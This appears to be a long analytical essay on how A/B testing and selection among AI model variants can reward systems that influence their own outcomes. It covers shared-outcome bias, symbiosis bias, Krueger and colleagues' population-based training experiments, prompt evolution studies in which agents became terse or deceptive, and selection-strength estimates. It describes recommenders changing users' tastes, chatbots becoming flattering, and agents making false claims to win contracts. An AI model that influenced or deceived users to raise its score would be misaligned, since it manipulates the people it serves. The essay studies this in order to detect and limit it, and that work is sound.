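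Carryover can be much larger than that. In the sleep-reminder test, late-night use was still 3.6% above the control group's in the eighth week after the campaign, and the gap was no smaller in any week between. If ordinary late-night use stayed about level, roughly two thirds or more of the extra use came after the platform switched off the boost. Luo and colleagues could see this because they followed the same two groups of users throughout. A platform that turned the boost on and off for everyone in alternate weeks would have credited much of the effect to the weeks without the boost.

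Experimenters can reduce carryover by making each turn longer or ignoring the first part of it, but both have drawbacks. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) explains that long turns let earlier effects fade, while frequent switching keeps the two variants balanced over time. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) adds that switchback experiments can produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments of a variant to a turn. It also offers a statistical test for carryover.

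Ignoring the days on which the previous forecast still affects drivers removes carryover and makes the measured difference more accurate. But it also brings back the reward for influence, because each forecast then gets full credit for its own effect on drivers.

### Forecasts that nobody sees

In *shadow scoring*, a developer records a variant's forecasts without showing them to anyone and checks them against events later. In the petrol example, if drivers see the honest forecast, the shadow forecast of 0.767 has a loss of 0.2144. This is worse than in any of the other tests because the variant gets no help from its own influence or anyone else's. Farina and Perdomo use the term *decoupled* performative risk for a model's expected loss on data shaped by a different model.

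Shadow scoring stops a challenger from influencing events, but the live model can still influence them. In the earlier case of an even chance and $k = 0.6$, telling everyone that a shortage is certain raises its probability to 80%. The live forecast then has a loss of 0.20, and an honest shadow forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.25. The developer would keep the alarmist forecast, although it is nearer the truth only because people believed it. This is the condition $kw > \tfrac{1}{2}$ again, with $w = 1$ for the live model. If $k$ is below one half, an honest shadow forecast beats a live one that exaggerates.

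Comparing shadow variants with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the live model, because no shadow variant can win by changing the event. Their scores still depend on how the live model affects events, so the top scorer will be a variant that predicts those effects well. A different variant might do best if nobody had published a forecast. Shadow scoring also can't measure engagement, which requires live users.

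### Recommenders that learn from each other's data

The variants discussed so far stay fixed during the test, but many recommenders keep learning, often from a shared pool of data on all users. Through that shared data, one variant can change how the other behaves, even if their two groups of users never interact. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

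Brennan and colleagues found signs that a new algorithm can affect the results of the old one it is tested against. In their test on a large recommender system, the new algorithm ran in a quarter of the countries and recommended more recently published content. Viewers in some of the other countries also started watching more of it, especially where their tastes were similar to those of viewers in the treated countries. The old algorithm probably learned which new videos people liked from the new algorithm's users. The effect ran mostly from the new algorithm to the old one, since similarity to other treated countries made almost no difference within the treated group. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison, which Brennan and colleagues do not regard as fully rigorous.

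A simplified form of their model shows what happens to the credit. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_0$ be the value of the data that the new and old algorithms generate, for whichever algorithm trains on them, and let $W$ be how strongly a typical user's recommendations depend on data from other users. If the company launched the new algorithm for everyone, better data would contribute

$$W(\gamma_1 - \gamma_0)$$

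to the improvement. In an A/B test with pooled data, this contribution vanishes from the comparison, because both algorithms train on the same mixture. As with the petrol forecasts in a single city, one variant produces a benefit and both receive it.

In a *data-diverted experiment*, each algorithm trains only on data from its own users. With an even split, each has half the usual amount of data, and the test measures half of the contribution, $W(\gamma_1 - \gamma_0)/2$. Brennan and colleagues also consider assigning whole clusters of similar users to the same algorithm, and dividing the content as well as the users. In a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, all three designs reduced the bias. In the worst cases, pooled data exaggerated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten.

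When each variant gets its own share of the content, viewers have less to choose from and watch less. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran identical recommenders at Snap for two groups of viewers, but let one group see new and little-known posts from 10% of creators and the other from 70%. The group with the smaller selection spent 12.3% less time on such posts and finished 19.0% fewer of them. Shen and colleagues estimate that keeping the loss of viewing time to 5% would take 47% of all viewers and creators for each variant, so only one test could run at a time.

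Data-diverted tests, which train each algorithm only on its own data, aim to show what would happen after a full launch. Brennan and colleagues say that a test should measure the feedback between an algorithm and its own data, and suppress the feedback between rival algorithms. That makes sense for this purpose. But a recommender that raises its score by gradually changing what its users want does so through feedback with its own data, so a data-diverted test gives it more of the credit for this than a test with pooled data would.

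Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems*, propose a method for choosing an experiment design when it is unclear how the variants will interfere with each other. It compares six designs on criteria such as cost, precision and how closely users' exposure in the test resembles a full launch. The method selected randomising users for one advertising dataset, alternating variants over time for one recommendation dataset and randomising clusters for another. None of the criteria concerns whether a variant's effect comes from influence that the developer wants to reward.

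Pooled data can still lead to the right choice. Li and colleagues study two algorithms that recommend cleaning companies and learn from all customers' ratings. An algorithm that explores too much keeps sending customers to companies it has already found to be worse. It makes these mistakes with or without a rival, so the test still ranks it last. The extreme case of exploring too little is a "greedy" algorithm, which always recommends the company with the best average rating so far. On its own, it can get stuck with a mediocre company after a few unlucky ratings, and its losses then grow in proportion to the number of customers. In a test with pooled data, its rival tries the other companies and the greedy algorithm learns from the results. Its expected losses then stay below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while its rival's keep growing. The greedy algorithm therefore wins, but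 once the company running the test launches it for everyone, it no longer has a rival to learn from.

Companies usually increase a new variant's traffic in steps. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether average performance across all users gets worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic. If it does, the winner's advantage may have come at the other variant's expense.

The petrol contest with shared outcomes would trigger the same warning. The honest forecast wins, but the average loss rises from 0.2078 to 0.2100 as the service's share of drivers grows from 10% to 100%. The test has picked the right forecast if the developer wants foresight, but the wrong one if the developer wants the best score after launch.

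## Experiments in which selection brought out hidden influence

In simple simulations, selection among learners has produced behaviour that makes later cases easier, even when gradient training discouraged it. The main evidence comes from Krueger and colleagues, whose experiments are a harder test than the $\theta_8$ example from the LessWrong debate, in which a large $\theta_8$ did not worsen a model's score. In two of their three experiments, the influential behaviour worsens the current score, so ordinary training tends to remove it.

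In an earlier version of this work, the 2019 workshop paper *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues argued that adding an outer loop to online training can give a learner an incentive to change its own data. The notice for a University of Cambridge seminar on that paper gives the example of a system that predicts when someone will want coffee, learns that they drink it in the morning, and starts waking them up when they try to sleep in.

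Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* to a learner that, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that wouldn't. A learner may still fail to *pursue* a revealed incentive because it has too little capacity or training. Negative results are therefore hard to interpret, since a recommender that doesn't change its users might only be failing to do so because it hasn't yet learned how.

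Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour either. A recommender with no incentive to change people's tastes may still change them by accident.

### Population-based training

For the outer loop, Krueger and colleagues mostly used *population-based training*, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced as a way to tune a model's settings while it trains. One such setting is the learning rate, the size $\eta$ of each gradient step. In the version that matters here, the method works like this:

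1. Many learners train in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own weights and settings.
2. After a fixed number of training steps, called the *interval*, the algorithm scores every learner.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, weights included.
4. It changes the settings at random, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

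The score in step 2 doesn't need a usable gradient. Jaderberg and colleagues selected translation models by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Engineers usually can't train on BLEU directly. In a small demonstration with two learners, most of the improvement came from the copying and only a little from the changed settings.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the algorithm also quickly copied the weights of agents that had explored well by luck to the other agents. Because it copies whatever scored well, it also copies a learner that scored well by making its own environment easier.

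### Two tests with a tempting shortcut

Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue an incentive once it is revealed. In each, the learner can improve its later scores by giving up some of its current score, and it fails the test if it does so.

The first test is a prediction problem with no inputs. In every round the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, both with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for the current round is therefore zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$, then $y_1$ is zero in the next round, so predicting zero for it gives no loss. Otherwise $y_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$.

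Predicting just above 0.5 for $y_2$ raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by $\sigma^2$ in the next. So the shortcut reduces total error in the long run whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. But each gradient descent update uses only the current round's error, so it leaves out the later reduction and, on average, moves the prediction back towards zero.

The second test is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent plays against its own choice from the round before, with these rewards:

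| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last round | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always adds ½ to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely if they earned more reward, and set it to ignore all future rewards. An agent trained this way should learn to defect, and defecting passes the test.

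The plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Learners often failed when population-based training was added, although the loss, the rewards and the inner training were the same. Failures were more common with shorter intervals and in larger populations (the prisoner's dilemma was tried with 10, 100 and 1,000 learners).

Both patterns make sense, because selection can only copy an influential learner if there is one to copy. If, say, one learner in 200 found the shortcut by chance, a population of 10 would include one about 5% of the time, and a population of 1,000 more than 99% of the time. A larger population therefore resolves the earlier objection about variation here.

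Shorter intervals between rounds of selection leave gradient descent less time to undo the effects of each round. In the prediction test, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss that adds up the squared errors, each step shrinks the prediction for $y_2$ by a fifth on average, so a prediction of 1 drops below 0.5 after four steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, this takes 35 steps. Population-based training also tunes the learning rate, so it could in principle favour low learning rates, which preserve the shortcut for longer, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

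### How a one-round score can reward earlier behaviour

The obvious explanation for the failures is that the outer loop has a longer time horizon. With an interval of ten rounds, an agent's choice in the ninth affects its reward in the tenth, which determines whether the algorithm copies the agent. To test whether a longer horizon is enough by itself, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE but maximised the total reward over the interval. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only if the interval was longer than one round.

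A longer horizon can't explain why population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploited a correlation between an agent's present policy and the state its past policy left behind. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it tends to start from the better row of the table.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability $c$, and did so in the last round too. Its average reward in a single round is

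$$c - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - 1).$$

The first $c$ comes from the last round's choice and the $-\tfrac{1}{2}c$ from the current one. Training holds the last round fixed, so the gradient includes only the second term, which falls as $c$ rises. Comparing agents lets both terms vary, and agents with a higher $c$ earn more on average. Retraining a petrol forecast on recorded shortages differs in the same way from comparing deployed forecasts, each on the shortages that occurred while it was in use.

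The algorithm copies the agents that did best in a single round, not those with the best average, and the highest reward, ½, goes to an agent that has just switched from cooperating to defecting. Krueger and colleagues discuss an example without gradient training in which five agents all cooperate until one starts to defect. The defector earns ½, and the algorithm copies it over one of the others. In the second round the new copy also earns ½, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector drops to −½. From the third round both defectors earn less than the steady cooperators, and the algorithm overwrites them one after the other. By the sixth round all five cooperate again. Selection can therefore protect cooperation against defectors, but the example doesn't explain how cooperation would start among defectors, where a lone cooperator begins with −1, the worst reward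 in the table.

Krueger and colleagues also looked for a method that could exploit the correlation without an outer loop, and found that *Q-learning* could. It keeps a running average of the reward each action has earned and usually takes the action with the higher average. They again gave future rewards no weight, and had the agent act at random 10% of the time. If cooperation and defection had been equally common in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action, so the average for cooperating mostly reflects cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and the average for defecting mostly reflects defecting after defecting, which earns −½.

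In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. Those averages imply that about 57% of defections and 7% of cooperative moves came right after a defection, and that the agent cooperated in roughly 86% of rounds. Whenever defecting began to look better, the agent presumably defected several times in a row, which brought the average for defecting back down.

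This result is fragile. Agents had to start with one artificial memory of a bad defection and a first round that followed cooperation, and without that start they all learned to defect. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 theoretical result by Bell and colleagues on environments that respond to an agent's policy. In these environments, agents that learn the values of actions can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, which roughly means one that still looks best to an agent already following it. Constant cooperation isn't ratifiable, because an agent that always cooperates would gain ½ by defecting once. That seems to fit the unsuccessful runs, in which the two averages stayed close together and the agent never entirely stopped defecting.

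For someone running an A/B test, the correlation between a variant and the users it is scored on matters more than the length of the measurement period, because a shorter period doesn't remove it. Suppose a company tests a chatbot for a week but counts only the users who return on the seventh day. The variant has been shaping those users for six days, and its score includes the effect. In both unit tests, rotating learners between environments broke this correlation and reduced failures to nearly the level of the plain learners.

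### A simulated news site

The third experiment models a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. Showing an article to a user increases their type's interest in the topic. It also changes how often users of that type come back, depending on how much they liked the topic to begin with.

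Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the same starting population of users. They did this 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without, using matching random seeds. Every ten steps, population-based training selected recommenders by accuracy and copied them without changing their settings.

With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner and reached higher accuracy. The mix of users and the users' interests also shifted faster, and the interests shifted further overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

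Some of this change would happen with any recommender, because the simulation is built so that showing people articles changes them. More accurate recommenders could also change users more simply by showing them articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared the amount of change at equal levels of accuracy. The recommenders under selection had changed their users more than the plain ones had when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below that.

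Krueger and colleagues take the threshold to mean that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. That may be right, but the pattern below the threshold could also arise because recommenders under selection reach any given accuracy sooner, when their users have had less time to change. The extra change above 60% is harder to explain this way and is the experiment's best evidence that selection rewarded influence as well as skill.

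The result also depends on the simulation's settings. It held as long as the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. In the main runs, the rate for the mix was ten times the rate for interests, though the two rates measure different things. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that when interests change too quickly, the recommender has to keep relearning its task, leaving selection nothing stable to act on. Rotating the recommenders between user populations, which had worked in the unit tests, did not significantly change the shift here.

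### Selection among language model prompts

More recent experiments apply selection to language models, testing related ideas rather than repeating the original tests. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, the agents worked on a sum involving products of five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a randomly rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

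In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, wrong answers were free but each token of output (a short piece of text) cost one unit. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, because the model calculates better when it writes out its working.

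Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents how the market worked and gave them no feedback or memory, so the agents couldn't have planned any of this. In a control that replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting prompts may itself favour careful working. The fall to 10% was therefore in the opposite direction to any drift in the control.

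This experiment shows that selecting on one trait can quickly change another that the selection rule ignores. It doesn't test influence over outcomes, because the agents' answers couldn't change the sums. Influence could change in the same way if, for instance, the prompts that make a chatbot pleasant also tend to make it flattering. But selection in the second market was very harsh. At the start, an average agent lost about 209 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in five rounds, and in 8 of the 10 runs every final agent descended from a single founder.

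*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that bid for contracts by making claims to a client, so their outputs did affect their results. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When deception was explicitly allowed, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max went from winning 12% of contracts to winning 56%, and it made more false claims. No gradient was involved here either, but an agent revising its pitch after reading why it lost is quite different from a developer keeping the better of two finished prompts. Before any rewriting, and without explicit permission to deceive, the models already made at least one false claim in 84% or more of the single-round sessions.

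### From toy environments to product tests

The unit tests show that adding selection can produce a system that gives up current performance to change its later data, even if the developer doesn't change the metric or the training method. They can't show how often this happens in products, because Krueger and colleagues made influence as easy as possible. In the prediction test, a learner only has to move one number past 0.5, and it gets the full benefit in the next round. A real recommender would have to find which of a vast number of possible outputs make users more predictable, and the benefit might be small, slow or hidden by noise.

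The simulations are realistic in one respect. Each learner had its own environment, so the learners' outcomes were separate, as they roughly are in an ordinary A/B test of a chatbot.

The amount of selection is much less realistic. Selecting among 20 recommenders every ten steps for a few hundred steps makes dozens of rounds, and the unit tests used up to 1,000 learners. By comparison, the mental-health chatbot Ash went through eight rounds and Meta's character models through 15 generations. YouTube's system comes closer to the experiments' number of rounds, although many of its own experiments may test changes that have little to do with influence.

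Population-based training also selects weights unusually directly, because it copies them many times within one training run. A developer who compares only learning rates or reward definitions can favour influential weights only indirectly, through the weights those settings produce. Choosing between finished checkpoints falls in between, since the developer picks the weights but may do so only once before the next round of training.

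A developer could still use the unit tests by running its own selection procedure on them, with the same number of variants, interval and scoring rule. Krueger and colleagues propose using the tests to compare learning algorithms in this way. If small learners fail the tests under a company's actual schedule, that schedule can reward influence when influence is easy. A pass would be weaker evidence, especially with only a few variants, because a larger pool might contain a learner whose influence selection would reward.

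## How to estimate the strength of selection

Small test environments can show that a selection schedule rewards influence, but not how strongly it would do so in a real product. A developer can estimate this from the number of competing variants, the correlation between influence and score, the number of rounds and the noise in the scores. The estimate is rough but usually good enough to distinguish a process that hardly favours influence from one that could build up a lot of it.

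### The information in one choice

The first step is to calculate the most information the selection could convey. Picking one of $n$ variants conveys at most $\log_2 n$ *bits*, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Deciding whether to launch an update therefore conveys at most 1 bit, choosing among ten variants about 3.3 bits, and choosing among a thousand about 10 bits. The mental-health chatbot Ash went through eight rounds that each compared two to four prompts, so the whole process conveyed at most 8 to 16 bits.

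Predictable decisions convey less. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected companies' published success rates for A/B tests, which run from about 8% to 33% with a median of 10%. If a company launches one in ten of its proposed updates, the average decision conveys only

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The ceiling means that a choice among $n$ variants can make a trait at most $n$ times as common among winners as it was among candidates, because the winner can only have the trait if at least one candidate does. If one candidate in a thousand has some elaborate way of manipulating users, a choice among ten has at most a 1% chance of launching such a candidate, however well it scores.

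### How far the winner leads

The second step is to work out how far ahead of the pool the winner is likely to be. If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected lead of the best one depends only on $n$, as long as the lead is in standard deviations. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a guide by the writer Gwern, tabulates exact values, such as 0.56 for two variants and 1.54 for ten. For any $n$ from 2 to 100 million, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that fits on a pocket calculator:

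$$i_n \approx \big(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4.$$

The lead grows slowly with the number of variants. Going from 10 variants to 100 takes about ten times as much testing and adds less than one standard deviation to the lead.

### From a better score to more influence

The third step multiplies this lead by $r$, the correlation across the pool between a variant's influence and its measured score. If the two traits follow a joint normal distribution, a variant whose score is one standard deviation above average has, on average, influence that is $r$ standard deviations above average. So the winner's expected lead in influence is

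$$S = r \, i_n.$$

*Selection strength* is how far the chosen variant differs on average from the pool it came from, measured in standard deviations of the trait.

| Variants compared | Most bits conveyed | Lead in score | Lead in influence, $r = 0.1$ | Lead in influence, $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
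| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

Whether 0.46 standard deviations matters depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose ten chatbot variants give flattering replies 3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. At $r = 0.3$, the winner's expected rate would be 3.46%. If the standard deviation were 5 points, it would be 5.3%.

These are averages, so a single choice can differ from them. With ten variants and $r = 0.3$, the winner has below-average influence nearly a third of the time, and it is rarely the most influential candidate. In Gwern's simulations, the top scorer of ten also came top on a second trait about 18% of the time when the correlation was 0.25, compared with the 10% expected if the traits were unrelated. So an auditor who finds that the winner wasn't the most influential variant learns very little about whether the process rewards influence.

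The hardest quantity to estimate is $r$, which depends on the test design as well as the variants and can be close to zero or negative when outcomes are shared. A developer could estimate it by measuring influence, or a stand-in such as the rate of flattering replies, for every candidate and correlating that measure with the scores. Ten candidates are far too few, because a sample correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. With 100 candidates from many tests, the interval would narrow to between 0.11 and 0.47.

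### Where the formula comes from

Animal breeders have the same problem, since they choose parents by what they can measure and want to know what the offspring will be like. Their standard tool is the *breeder's equation*, which Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives as

$$\text{response} = h^2 \times \text{selection differential}.$$

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed their population's average. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variation between animals that comes from genes with simple additive effects. If a farmer breeds cows that give 1,000 litres more milk than average with equally well-chosen bulls, and $h^2$ is 0.3, the equation predicts a rise of 300 litres in the next generation. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* expresses the differential as a number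 of standard deviations multiplied by the size of one standard deviation, which is how the table above measures the lead.

Selection can also change a trait that nobody selected directly. Melchinger, Fernando and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*, credit the statistician Cochran with working out how a target trait responds when breeders select on something correlated with it. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* predicts the change in an unselected trait by multiplying the response in the selected trait by the genetic correlation between the two.

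Melchinger and colleagues also note that the equation strictly applies to a single population, with the same correlation for every candidate. A pool of chatbot variants can easily violate that assumption. Suppose nine candidates are small prompt edits and the tenth is a retrained model from a group whose scores vary three times as much. Even if both groups have the same average score, the retrained model is selected nearly a third of the time, rather than a tenth. If retrained models also vary more in their influence, an estimate based on the prompt edits will be too low.

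A more general result, the *Price equation*, separates what selection does from what happens afterwards. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the change in a trait's average as

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z),$$

where $z$ is the trait, $w$ is a variant's share of the successors relative to its share of the original pool, and $\Delta z$ is the difference between a variant and its successor. If a developer keeps one variant out of $n$, then $w$ is $n$ for the winner and zero for the others, and the covariance works out to the winner's trait minus the pool's average. The second term, which Gardner calls transmission, covers whatever retraining or editing does to the winner. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* notes that the breeder's equation can be derived from this one.

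The petrol forecasts illustrate both terms. The two candidates forecast 0.70 and 0.767, an average of 0.733. Choosing the higher one adds 0.033. Retraining it on the shortages that followed then lowers its forecast by 0.053, to 0.713. Selection favoured exaggeration, but retraining more than offset it, so the next forecast exaggerates less than the original two did on average.

The Price equation can account for the results of a finished round of selection, but predicting the next round requires assumptions about what carries over. Critics have compared the equation to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that it defines selection and was never meant to predict anything.

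### Several rounds

With ten variants per round and $r = 0.3$, selection would raise influence by about 0.46 standard deviations per round, or about 5.5 standard deviations over a year of monthly rounds. If influence were normally distributed, fewer than one in 50 million of the original candidates would have that much. Even a modest correlation could therefore have a large effect within a year.

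This calculation needs each winner's extra influence to carry over to the next round in full, and it often doesn't. A developer may build the next generation on a new base model, or retrain on fresh data as the petrol service did. If a fraction $c$ of the accumulated lead survives each time, then

$$L_{k+1} = c\,L_k + S,$$

where $L_k$ is the lead after round $k$. With $S = 0.46$ and half the lead surviving, it never gets above 0.92 however many rounds there are. With 90% surviving, twelve rounds give about 3.3. A chain of edits to one system prompt probably keeps far more of its past than a chain of retrained models, so it deserves more suspicion per round.

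The calculation also assumes that every round has the same amount of fresh variation, but selection tends to use variation up. In one form of this, which breeders call the *Bulmer effect*, the chosen parents resemble each other, so the families they produce differ less than before. Hill explains that the breeder's equation can be applied directly only to the first generation of selection, because selection changes the genetic variation used to predict later generations. In the simulated market for language model prompts, most runs ended with the descendants of a single founder, so new variety could come only from rewriting. If the spread of influence shrinks by a fifth each round, twelve rounds give a total gain of about 2.1 standard deviations of the original pool, and further rounds add little.

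The correlation $r$ can also change. If a little flattery brings users back but a lot puts them off, $r$ falls towards zero as the variants become more flattering, and may turn negative.

Selection will not necessarily run out. Hill describes the rise in the milk yields of American Holstein cows since 1957 as spectacular and consistent with a model in which very many genes each have a tiny effect. Dairy farming meets both conditions well, because calves inherit their parents' genes and reproduction keeps reshuffling them. A company whose AI agents write new variants of the last winner every week comes closer to meeting these conditions than one that starts again from a new base model twice a year.

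### How many cases a small gain needs

Noise weakens selection by lowering $r$, because a variant's measured score depends partly on luck, which is unrelated to its influence. If half the variance in measured scores is noise, a correlation of 0.3 between influence and the true score falls to 0.21 for the measured score, and the lead in influence from choosing among ten variants drops from 0.46 to 0.33.

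A developer reduces noise by collecting more cases. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a standard rule for the number needed per variant:

$$N \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score for a single case and $\delta$ is the difference the developer wants to detect. With this many cases, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$.

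In the petrol example, influence improved the Brier score by 0.0027. The squared standard deviation for one event averages about 0.046 across the two forecasts, so

$$N \approx \frac{16 \times 0.046}{0.0027^2} \approx 100{,}000.$$

A service would need that many independent, resolved events for each forecast. A consumer product can have that many cases in a day, although trips in the same city on the same rainy evening aren't independent. A forecasting team that resolves 500 questions a year would need 400 years to resolve enough for both arms.

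The number of cases needed per arm falls steeply as the strength of the influence, $k$, increases. Raising $k$ from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the number to about 12,500, and lowering $k$ to 0.1 raises it to about 2.4 million.

Differences in foresight can be much easier to detect. If the service shadow-scores the exaggerated forecast while the honest one is live, most of the luck affects both scores equally and cancels. About 1,500 events would then be enough to notice that the exaggerated forecast is worse, and the small forecasting team could score that many in three years.

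A test too small to reach statistical significance can still favor the influential forecast. If the service ignores significance and keeps whichever forecast scored better after 1,000 separate events each, it will pick the influential one about 61% of the time. After 100 events each, it will do so 53 or 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A team with few cases therefore selects only weakly for influence, mainly because its evidence is weak, and for the same reason it is unlikely to find better forecasters this way.

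### The winner's curse

A winner has usually been lucky as well as good, so its measured lead tends to exaggerate its true lead. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. If half the variance in measured scores is noise, on average about half of the winner's lead will disappear in a repeat test.

Requiring statistical significance makes the exaggeration worse in small tests. With 1,000 events per petrol forecast, a difference must reach about 0.019 to count as significant. The true gain from influence is 0.0027, so any significant result in favour of influence would overstate the gain at least sevenfold.

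*Power Analysis is Essential* was a response to a real case of this kind. A 2023 study of 919 visits to a website found that rounding the corners of square buttons raised the click rate by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each, and measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them distinguishable from zero.

The curse also affects the choice of model versions. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 slightly altered copies of a small language model on 200 school mathematics problems and ranked them by accuracy. Over the lower three quarters of the ranking, copies that did better on these problems also did better on new ones. Near the top, accuracy on the selection problems rose by another eight points, to 88%, but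 accuracy on two other sets of problems stayed flat. Choosing with 1,000 problems instead of 200 gave better winners, raising the worst run's accuracy from about 68% to 71% in a related comparison.

Some winners have no real advantage at all. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* gives a formula for the share of significant improvements that are false, which depends on how often proposed changes truly work. If one in ten does, and the tests have 80% power, then

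$$\frac{0.025 \times 0.9}{0.025 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 22\%.$$

The 0.025 is half the usual 0.05 because only improvements count as wins. When the score difference is pure luck, the choice selects neither for nor against influence. An auditor should also expect a winner's score to drop somewhat after launch because luck helped it win, and shouldn't take the drop as a sign that its influence has worn off.

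### One bit per proposed update

Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, compares the A/B testing of chatbots to evolution. If updates were random mutations of a model and the software around it, and only those that improved user retention survived, A/B testing would be a form of evolutionary optimisation. But he says its total power has been quite low so far, because each proposed update gets a single bit of feedback. He therefore doubts that A/B tests have done much to shape chatbots' behaviour, though he thinks this may be changing.

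Choosing AI models by their deployment results resembles evolution, in one way more closely than competition among most human institutions does. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern lists what evolution requires: things that replicate, variation among them, and selection. Companies vary and go bankrupt, but a successful company can't copy whatever made it successful, so companies don't improve steadily the way bred animals do. Model variants can be copied perfectly. Unlike random mutations, though, model updates usually have a reason behind them, because engineers or AI agents propose them. This makes progress faster than random mutation would, and much of its direction comes from the proposals and only part from the tests.

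Paleka's estimate for the second claim is, if anything, too high. A company that launches one in ten of the updates it tests gets less than half a bit from each decision, and some of that is noise. The gains from long test programmes also look modest. Kohavi and Linowski's team cite 250 experiments on Airbnb's search results over a year and a half that together raised bookings and other conversions by 6%. The average successful experiment added 0.3%, so about 20 of the 250 must have succeeded. At that success rate, all 250 decisions conveyed at most about 100 bits.

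The number of bits limits how finely selection can shape behaviour, but not how much harm one choice can do. Even a hundred bits can't specify a detailed strategy for keeping users hooked if nothing like it exists among the candidates, but one bit is enough to launch a harmful variant that is already there. Suppose training has made half of all candidates noticeably more flattering, and the flattering ones always score better. Choosing the better of two candidates then launches a flattering variant 75% of the time, and choosing the best of four does so 94% of the time.

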